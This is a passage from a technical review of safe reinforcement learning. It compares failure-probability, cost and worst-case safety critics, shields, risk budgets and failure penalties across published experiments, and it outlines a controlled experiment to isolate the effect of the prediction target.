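For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discount, the total can be written as

P(failure) = V*(s₀) + E[Σₜ (Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ))],

where the sum covers the steps before a failure. Each bracket is the extra risk of the chosen action compared with the safest one. The formula holds because Q* at one step is the average of V* at the next, so the intermediate terms cancel. In the ledge example V* is zero, and the extra risks are 0.01, then 0.99 × 0.01, then 0.99² × 0.01, and so on, since the robot can take another risk only if it has not fallen.

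Heck and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. At each choice, it can take or avoid an additional 10% risk. Either risky choice has a 19% failure probability if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so both pass a 20% threshold, but an agent that makes both fails with probability 27.1%.

Practical shields often have this weakness by design. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores the risk already taken because this keeps the calculation tractable. Heck and colleagues tested a shield that allows a fixed amount of extra risk per action. In a power-management task, an unshielded agent failed with probability 47.9%. The shield allowed all of its actions, so this probability did not change whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%.

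### Keeping account of risk

An engineer can divide the total limit ε among the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give each step t its own threshold εₜ and require the thresholds to add up to no more than ε. A 5% limit split evenly over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. For a task without a deadline, they suggest εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which adds up to ε over infinitely many steps.

The formula above also works with the backup policy in place of best avoidance. If the backup has no risk at the start, the total risk is at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem allows the backup to start with any risk below ε, but this risk has to be added to the sum. Suppose the limit is 5% over five steps, with 1% for each step, and every first action has a 4% risk of immediate failure. The backup takes the first step, and the filter then accepts a risk of just under 1% at each of the other four. The total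 risk is about 7.8%. To stay within the limit, the engineer has to deduct the backup's starting risk before dividing the rest among the steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares too conservative in practice, so they instead describe a running budget from which they subtract only the risk of failure on the next step. Subtracting an action's whole future risk would count the same danger more than once. If a 1% danger lies ten steps ahead, for instance, the agent would subtract that 1% at every step on the way.

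This rule can deduct too little from the budget. If the shortcut has a 1% chance of starting a slide that ends in a fall two steps later, the immediate risk is zero, so the budget never shrinks and the robot can keep taking the shortcut. Brahmanage and Kumar's budget rule avoids this by lowering the budget after good luck, and *ProSh* (2025) similarly keeps its risk budget approximately constant on average from one step to the next. On four small tasks with known transition probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli's method stayed within the limit on three and failed in 4.9% of episodes on the fourth, where the limit was 4%. That difference is roughly as large as the reported uncertainty.

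Heck and colleagues add up the extra risks along the path the agent has taken, weighting each by the probability of reaching that point. With a limit of 5%, the robot could take the shortcut five times, for a total risk of 4.9%, and would then have to use the safe path.

A shield that observes an agent on one path can't tell what the agent would have done on another. Heck and colleagues give an example in which a coin flip sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and an action that always causes failure, and the probability of failure may be at most 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails. A shield that sees the agent choose the fatal action in one room can't tell which of these policies the agent is following. They use this example to prove that,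 for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always stop every unsafe policy and leave every safe policy alone.

Their solution is to permit only a set of risky choices whose worst combination stays within the limit. The shield can extend this set between episodes, based on which choices the agent tries to make. In the power-management task with a 5% limit, this shield allowed 84% of choices, and the agent failed with probability 4.7%. The method requires a known model of the system.

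In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) decide when to intervene based on how much riskier an action is than following a fixed backup policy. They also penalise the agent for every intervention, so that it learns to do without the filter. Under their conditions, the trained policy's discounted failure probability is at most the backup's plus an error term for imperfect training. The trained policy may earn much less reward, though, if the filter would often override the best policy. At γ = 0.99, their bound on the lost reward is uninformative once the chance of an intervention reaches one half.

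### When the critic evaluates the filtered policy

If a critic predicts the failure probability of the filtered policy itself at γ = 1, the score of the first action is the agent's total risk. So if the first action passes a threshold of 0.01, the total risk is at most 1%.

In the ledge example, the critic needs the number of remaining steps as an input. With one step left, the shortcut scores 0.01 and passes. With two left, it scores 0.0199 because the robot will take the shortcut again on the last step, and the filter rejects it. The filter also rejects it at every earlier step, so over 100 steps the robot takes the safe path 99 times and the shortcut once.

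Without a deadline, no consistent critic exists for this example. If the filter always allows the shortcut, the robot eventually falls, so the shortcut scores 1 and the filter should block it. If the filter always blocks the shortcut, taking it just once would score 0.01, so the filter should allow it. During training, the filter could keep switching between allowing and blocking the shortcut.

Even if an action's total risk is low, it can lead to a state where no action passes the threshold. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of sending a car into a skid that always ends in a crash, and is otherwise harmless. It scores 0.05 and passes a threshold of 0.1. If the car skids, every action scores 1 and none passes. The guarantee still holds, because the initial 5% already includes the skids, but the software needs a rule for choosing an action when none passes.

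### When a discounted critic separates safe from doomed states

For a deterministic system under best avoidance, discounting doesn't have to blur the boundary of the safe set. In a safe state, some behaviour avoids failure forever, so the best score is exactly 0. In a doomed state, failure is unavoidable, and the best behaviour delays it as long as possible. If the delay can never exceed N steps, the score is at least γᴺ. Any threshold ε with

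0 ≤ ε < γᴺ

therefore separates the safe states from the doomed ones exactly. The same applies to actions if N includes the step the action takes. Castellano and colleagues describe discounted critics as approximate, but in this case only the scores of doomed states change, not their classification.

The car in the earlier example needs four seconds, or 40 steps, to stop from top speed. If the car is too close to the wall, even the hardest braking can't delay the crash beyond 40 steps. At γ = 0.99, γ⁴⁰ is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.1 works. At γ = 0.9, γ⁴⁰ is 0.015. Holding speed at 40 metres from the wall then leads to a crash about 32 steps later but scores about 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the filter accepts it.

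The size of the gap also determines how accurate the critic has to be. If the threshold is halfway between 0 and γᴺ, the critic classifies every state correctly as long as its errors are smaller than γᴺ/2. That limit is 0.33 for the car at γ = 0.99, but only 0.003 for a system that can delay failure for 500 steps.

The separation fails when outcomes are random. At γ = 0.99, a 5% risk of failure on the next step and a guaranteed failure 300 steps away both score about 0.05. A threshold on this score can't accept the first and reject the second.

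It also fails if a doomed system can take arbitrarily long to reach failure. A pencil takes longer to fall the closer it starts to its balance point. If nothing can correct its tilt, every tilted state is doomed, but the scores approach zero near the balance point, so any positive threshold misses some of these states. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that a finite look-ahead is enough to detect every unacceptable risk. Their examples are a car that can no longer stop in time and a submarine that runs out of oxygen if it doesn't surface.

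### How large a penalty has to be

Instead of training a separate critic, an engineer can subtract a penalty from the ordinary return when the agent fails. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask how large the penalty must be for the best policy to avoid failure whenever it can. They consider deterministic systems and assume that every doomed state leads to failure within T steps. In discrete time, any penalty above the following value is enough:

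p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + ΔR/γ − V_min] / γᵀ.

R is the highest reward per step in doomed states. ΔR is the largest difference in immediate reward between an action that doesn't lead to a safe state and one that does. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe behaviour earns from any safe state. The top line therefore measures how much more the agent could earn by giving up safety. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the discount on a penalty that may arrive T steps later.

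For the car, with T = 40 and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 52 is enough at γ = 0.99, but the formula gives 743 at γ = 0.9. In theory a larger penalty does no harm, because a policy that never fails never incurs it, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty works. With a penalty of 1, the negated value function is a critic that predicts the discounted probability of failure under the policy that best avoids it. Massiani and colleagues find that a threshold of zero on this critic recovers the safe set. They tested this with γ = 0.6 on a simplified satellite that had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. Every threshold on the critic from 0 up to 0.0054 separated safe from doomed states.

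Adding a task reward can make the threshold much harder to choose. When the satellite earned reward for being at the right distance, whatever its speed, it needed a penalty of 111. When it instead lost reward for high speed and fuel use, the penalty it needed rose to 136, and only thresholds between 4.53 and 4.54 recovered the whole safe set. A score that mixes danger with reward may therefore produce a safe policy but still be awkward to use as a filter.

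The result doesn't extend to a limit that permits some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a safe action that earns nothing and a rewarding action that leads to failure. At γ = 0.1, a discounted risk limit of 0.01 lets the agent choose the rewarding action 10% of the time. The best policy always chooses that action if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same value, so no penalty can make the agent choose the 10% mixture over the others. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the value function, because changing the network's values for doomed states can also change its values for safe ones.

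### A safety filter based on Q-learning

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) builds on this theory and uses learned critics as safety constraints for new tasks. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) also train a critic by ordinary reinforcement learning, but they change the penalty so that an engineer doesn't need to know how long failure can take.

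In the danger convention, their critic receives a signal between −1 and 0 at each safe step, with lower values farther from the failure set. If the system fails at step t of an episode, the signal is

1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

The penalty grows over time at the same rate that discounting shrinks it. Its discounted value from any step is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ), however long the agent delays the failure. The credit for safe steps is always smaller, so doomed states score above zero and safe states below it. The filter uses zero as its threshold and replaces each rejected action with the lowest-scoring one.

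The method needs a maximum episode length and the elapsed time as an input. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start of an episode and about 2.3 million after 1,000 steps, which could make a network hard to train. The separation also requires failures to happen before the episode ends. If a car can no longer avoid the wall but would hit it just after the cutoff, the episode contains only safe steps.

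The theoretical threshold was not strict enough in practice. In a simulated driving task, Sue and colleagues searched for a good threshold and chose −67.38. With it, all episodes in ten training runs were safe, and the filtered agent averaged a return of 7.1, compared with 2.8 for an equally safe Lagrangian method. An unfiltered agent averaged 46.4 but stayed safe in fewer than 2% of episodes. The filter also kept a random policy and two of three separately trained policies safe in every episode, and the third was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

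Sue and colleagues then tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The training simulator was typically off by about 15 degrees, and the filter worked on the real limb only with a threshold of −90. If γ was 0.99, the safest possible score would be about −100, so this threshold would require almost the greatest possible clearance. They describe the filter as very conservative at this setting and acknowledge that it has no safety guarantee when the learned critic is inaccurate.

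## Experiments that compare the targets

To test whether the choice of target makes an agent safer, most researchers have built a new method around one target and compared it with older methods built around another. These methods usually differ in more than the target, so a better result doesn't show which difference caused it.

The choice of metric can also favour one type of critic. Safety benchmarks usually report total cost per episode, which a cost critic is trained to predict and failure-probability and margin critics are not. On this metric, an agent with a brief violation in every episode can look safer than one with rare but long violations.

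### From a cost budget to a worst-case limit and back

In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual limit on cumulative cost with a limit on the worst margin. They argue that an expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment. Their method, RCRL, maximises reward while keeping the worst-case score at or below zero. The critic predicts this score assuming that the policy in training keeps acting, and it learns with Fisac and colleagues' discounted backup.

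The limit applies to every starting state, so RCRL also learns a separate penalty weight λ(s) for each state. If failure is unavoidable from a state, no policy can meet the limit there, so the weight rises to its maximum. The agent then largely ignores reward and tries to minimize the worst violation.

In their main test, Yu and colleagues had a simulated drone follow a circular path while staying between two heights. Parts of the circle lay outside this band, so the drone could track the circle more closely by leaving the band. They trained each method five times. RCRL finished with no violations and tracked the path accurately inside the band. A method with a cost critic and one with a fixed penalty both earned more reward but kept leaving the band.

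The drone test doesn't isolate the target, because RCRL differed from the cost method in at least four ways:

- RCRL's critic learned from a signed margin, which shows how close the drone is to the limit. The cost critic learned from a 0/1 flag, which changes only when the drone crosses it.
- RCRL had a penalty weight for each state, and the cost method had one weight for all states.
- RCRL's weight had a learning rate of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the cost method.
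- RCRL required a worst margin of zero or less from every state where that was possible. The cost method limited an average, and any limit above zero permits some violations.

A third comparison method used the same signed margin as RCRL but no long-range forecast. It applied a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the margin may rise towards zero at each moment. The drone violated no constraints, but it flew horizontally and tracked the circle badly. This is evidence that looking further ahead helps, but it doesn't show whether a maximum is a better forecast than a sum. The result may also depend on the rule's strictness, which the researchers set by hand.

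Yu and colleagues then tested RCRL on three Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots steer around obstacles using distance sensors. RCRL had the lowest violation rates at the end of training, with reward similar to or better than that of the other methods. It had more violations early on because it explores the edge of the safe set instead of staying well inside it.

A year later, Ganai, Gong and colleagues used RCRL as a baseline in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They object that a worst-case critic gives a weak learning signal. Suppose a robot's path contains one violation of depth 0.5 and ten of depth 0.4. If the robot learns to avoid the ten smaller ones, its undiscounted cost falls from 4.5 to 0.5, but its worst margin stays at 0.5, so the critic's output does not reflect the improvement. They also point out that an agent that minimises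 its worst violation may never return to the safe set, even when it could.

Their own method, RESPO, uses two targets. A failure-probability critic p(s) estimates whether the agent can still stay free of violations, and a cost critic V_c tells it how to behave if it can't. With V for the expected reward, the policy minimises the average of

(1 − p)(−V + λV_c) + pV_c.

When p is 0, the agent maximises reward with a cost limit of zero. When p is 1, it ignores reward and minimises the discounted sum of violations. Ganai and colleagues update p more slowly than the policy, so that it approaches the failure probability of a very safe policy rather than that of the current one. In their tests, updating p faster or slower than this made the agent overcautious, with low reward.

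The RESPO experiments used six simulated tasks, including navigation, drone flight and running under a speed limit. RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the safety methods and had few or no violations. RCRL did less well than in its original paper. On a task that required pressing buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. RCRL also had high reward and high cost on a task with a rolling ball, and low reward and low cost on a driving task.

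Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of the target. Ganai and colleagues gave RCRL the same estimate of p as RESPO but kept RCRL's worst-case critic, and this version accumulated very high costs. A cost method with a limit of zero and no estimate of p had few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

In their definition, the margin h is zero in every safe state and positive during a violation. Limiting either the sum or the maximum of h to zero therefore permits the same policies, those that never cause a violation. The test compares how well each critic guides learning towards these policies, and what the agent does when no such policy is available. It is good evidence that the sum gives more guidance when the aim is to reduce total cost, but weaker evidence against worst-case critics in general, because the score was total cost and this h leaves out how much clearance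 a safe state has. Yu and colleagues' critic learned partly from that clearance.

### Counting every violation or only the first

Simsir and colleagues used RESPO as a baseline for their method, RADPO, which trains a diffusion policy. Such a policy turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in steps. RADPO subtracts βλV(s′) from the reward at each environment step, where β is a fixed coefficient and λ is the weight that rises while the measured cost is above the budget. V is a failure-probability critic with a discount factor of 0.9. Episodes continue after a violation, so V predicts when the next violation will come and does not account for later ones.

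This seems a poor match for a budget of 25 violations per episode, since V never exceeds 1. But the agent pays the penalty at every step, and the penalties add up. If γ is the discount factor for reward, the accumulated penalty before multiplying by βλ is

G = E[V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + γ²V(s₃) + …].

Simsir and colleagues prove that

Q_c ≤ E[c(s₀, a₀)] + c_max δG,

where Q_c is the expected cost with a discount factor δ no larger than γ, and c_max is the largest possible cost per step. The proof uses the fact that V equals 1 in every violating state, so G includes every future violation at least once. A policy with a low accumulated penalty must therefore have a low future cost.

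G also includes the warnings before a violation, so it can be much larger than the cost. Simsir and colleagues show that it is at most 1/(1 − 0.9/γ) times the discounted number of future violations, or 11 times when γ = 0.99. G comes close to this limit when a single violation follows a long safe stretch. In an unbroken run of ten violations, only the first follows a safe stretch, so G is about twice the discounted number of violations. RADPO's penalty therefore discourages ten scattered violations far more than ten consecutive ones, while a total budget counts them equally.

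The accumulated penalty also reverses the critic's ranking of early and late violations. V is higher when a violation is closer, but a single violation on the next step adds 1 to G, while one 20 steps later adds about 7.7 because G also includes the warnings on the way. An agent that can't avoid a violation therefore gets a lower G by committing it immediately than by delaying it 20 steps. Simsir and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty changes the relative weight of violations at different times.

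One experiment compared RADPO with five other methods on four navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with six training runs per method and a cost budget of 25. On the two navigation tasks that involved circling between virtual walls, RADPO had a higher average reward and a lower average cost than every other safety method. It also had the highest reward on the two tasks that involved reaching goals among hazards. On four of the speed-limit tasks, no other method beat RADPO on both reward and cost. On the other two, Ant and Hopper, other methods offered better combinations of reward and cost.

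RESPO did worse than RADPO on both measures in the circling tasks, even though its cost limit was zero and RADPO's was 25. This is weak evidence about their targets because the methods differ in other ways. RESPO uses a simpler kind of policy and learns only from recent experience, while RADPO reuses old data, and both were trained for the same number of steps. The other baselines also differed from RADPO in their policies, network sizes and number of updates.

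A smaller experiment in the same paper is the best available comparison between a failure-probability critic and a cost critic. Simsir and colleagues replaced V with a cost critic and kept the rest of the method, including the way the score reduces the reward. Both critics learned from the same 0/1 flag. A cost critic's scores are usually larger, so the researchers lowered β so that both critics gave the same average penalty. Otherwise, any difference in behaviour might have come only from the larger penalty.

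In the task with a car that drives to goals among eight hazards, β was 0.05 for the failure-probability critic and 0.01 for the cost critic. If both critics used a discount factor of 0.9, they would give the same score when only one violation lies ahead. At the same λ, the penalty for that violation would be five times as large with the failure-probability critic as with the cost critic. A permanent violation would score 1 on the failure-probability critic and 10 on the cost critic, so the penalty would be half as large with the failure-probability critic. The experiment therefore tests whether it is better to concentrate the penalty on the approach to a violation or on long violations.

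| Task | Result with the failure-probability critic, compared with the cost critic |
|---|---|
| Car among hazards | Higher reward, fewer violations |
| Point robot circling between walls | Similar reward, fewer violations late in training |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | Fewer violations, but lower peak reward |

These results favour the failure-probability critic. The choice of metric can't explain this, because success was measured by total cost, which is the quantity the cost critic predicts. Simsir and colleagues suggest that warnings help most when an agent can anticipate and avoid a violation, as with hazards. They expect less benefit when violations last for many steps, because the cost already gives a strong signal.

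The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target. The researchers had tuned several settings for RADPO on each task and reused them for the cost critic. Each agent also collected its own training data, so an early difference in behaviour could grow. RADPO's critic learns with a classification loss, which doesn't suit a cost critic, whose training targets can exceed 1. The paper shows curves for three tasks but no table of final values, so the size of the advantage is unclear. In another test, a higher discount factor made RADPO more cautious, especially on HalfCheetah, so the ranking might also depend on the discount factor.

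### When only the signal or the learning method changes

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, combine a worst-case critic with a cost critic. Their car must swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. The margin h combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. A worst-case critic learns from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by professional drivers, which the researchers expanded to about 4.4 million training steps by mirroring and shifting the data. Its score V then becomes the cost for a second critic:

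c = V/ε_V, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here ε_V is a positive constant that sets how quickly the cost reaches 1. The cost is zero while V indicates that the car can still avoid failure, and it rises once V indicates that the car can't. The second critic predicts the discounted sum of these costs, and the agent tries to keep this sum at or below 1.

To test whether looking ahead helps, Jiang and colleagues replaced V in this formula with the current margin h. In a separate test, they changed how the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ. Their full method uses a PID controller, which responds to the present excess cost, its accumulated past and its trend. The alternative is the ordinary update, which raises or lowers λ in proportion to the excess. The table shows averages over ten random seeds in simulation.

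| Cost signal and weight update | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the target | Highest V | Mean steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score, PID update | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 |
| Current margin, PID update | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 |
| Worst-case score, ordinary update | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 |

The first two rows use the same learning algorithm and cost critic and differ only in the cost signal, so comparing them tests the benefit of a forward-looking cost. The comparison doesn't test whether predicting a maximum works better than predicting a sum, because both versions predict a sum of costs.

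The evidence for a safety benefit is also limited. No version had a collision. The highest-V column favours the first method because that method learned to keep V low. The target column is fairer, since a run succeeded only if the car stayed on the road, kept its heading under control and passed the obstacle. But if each percentage describes ten runs, the first two methods had only three failures in 20 runs between them. If the two methods were equally reliable, all three failures would still fall under the same method about 21% of the time.

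The researchers also drove a real car at about 15 metres per second on a low-grip surface. The car's peak rate of turning was 15.5 degrees per second with their method, and 32.1 with a controller that planned a path and then followed it. The two controllers have almost nothing in common, so the improvement can't be credited to the critic's target.

A test on Hopper, the one-legged robot, shows how changing the target can affect learning. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) trains a critic to predict the probability of reaching a goal region without failing first. For comparison, it also trains a critic with no goal and no discount, using only falls within 500 steps as a signal. At a failure-probability threshold of 1%, this second critic classed every state as unsafe.

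The paper attributes this to the training data, in which falls are the only known outcomes, so nothing pulls the predictions towards safety. This agrees with the theory that an undiscounted failure equation has many solutions, including one that predicts that failure is certain in every state. A goal adds states with a known safe outcome. The strict threshold may exaggerate the problem, though, because a critic that overestimates every risk by slightly more than one percentage point would also reject every state.

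*λ-Reachability* compares critics that all estimate the worst margin and differ only in how they learn it. Their error rates on the humanoid still differed widely, so an experiment that gives one target a better learning method could produce a large difference that the target did not cause. For reference, the paper also trains a critic directly on the worst margin recorded in each run, without using the critic's own estimates. This is possible only in controlled tasks where the recordings show everything that matters.

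### An experiment that would isolate the target

Castellano and colleagues' pendulum test and Rao and colleagues' comparison with a separate safety filter also changed several things at once. A controlled comparison would use the same data, network and continuation policy for every critic, and would set the thresholds so that all the filters have the same measured failure rate.

It would also need to separate the information a critic receives from what the critic does with it. An engineer can do this by training four critics on two signals. The first signal is the flag i(s), which is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise. The second is a graded signal,

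g(s) = max{0, 1 + h(s)/m},

where m is the clearance below which a near miss starts to count. This signal is 0 at a clearance of m or more, 1 at the edge of the failure set and higher inside it.

| | Flag i | Graded signal g |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Cost critic: E[Σₜ γᵗi(sₜ)] | Graded cost critic: E[Σₜ γᵗg(sₜ)] |
| Discounted maximum | Failure-probability critic: E[maxₜ γᵗi(sₜ)] | Worst-case critic: E[maxₜ γᵗg(sₜ)] |

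The lower left entry is a failure-probability critic because the largest value of γᵗi(sₜ) in a run is γᵀ, where T is the time of the first failure. Entries in the same column differ only in the operation, and entries in the same row differ only in the signal. Yu and colleagues' drone test changed both, because it compared the upper left entry with a form of the lower right one.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

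1. The engineer chooses a simulator with random outcomes and trains one backup policy, which stays fixed from then on.
2. The simulator starts from many different states, takes one of many possible actions and then lets the backup policy act for 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, anything later has less than 1% of its original weight.
3. The engineer calculates all four quantities for each recorded run. Networks of the same size then learn to predict them from the first state and action, with the same loss and ten random initialisations per critic. Dividing each set of labels by its standard deviation puts them on a similar scale without changing how a critic ranks actions.
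4. Each critic filters the same fixed task policy. When it rejects an action, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode, as the critic assumes.
5. The engineer adjusts each threshold until 1% of test episodes contain a failure, then runs new episodes with the same starting states and random disturbances for every filter.

When two filters have the same failure rate, the better critic is the one whose filter lets the agent earn more reward. The failure rates have to be matched precisely, which takes many episodes. With 1,000 episodes and a failure rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so one filter could easily be twice as dangerous as another without the engineer noticing. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points. The engineer should also repeat the comparison at other failure rates, because a critic that is best at 5% may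 not be best at 0.1%.

The results should include the failure rate, the number of violating steps and the worst margin, since two filters that fail equally often can differ in how long and how badly they fail. They should also separate completed runs from incomplete ones, because an agent can keep its costs low by staying somewhere safe and never finishing its task. Pan and colleagues report that this often happened with the methods they compared with their own.

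If every run stops at its first violation, the cost critic and the failure-probability critic have identical labels. Any difference between their filters then comes from random initialisation and imperfectly matched thresholds, so the engineer can see how large a difference must be before attributing it to the choice of target. The engineer could then let violations last for one, ten or a hundred steps to test Simsir and colleagues' suggestion that warnings matter less when violations are long.

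The labels in this first experiment come from complete runs, so it measures how useful each target is when all the critics can learn their targets equally directly. A second round would train the same four critics on the same recordings with their Bellman backups. If a target did well in the first round and badly in the second, the problem would be in learning it through backups, not in using it as a filter. Each critic should guide the training of its own policy only after these two rounds, because the agents would then visit different states and the critics would no longer share the same data.
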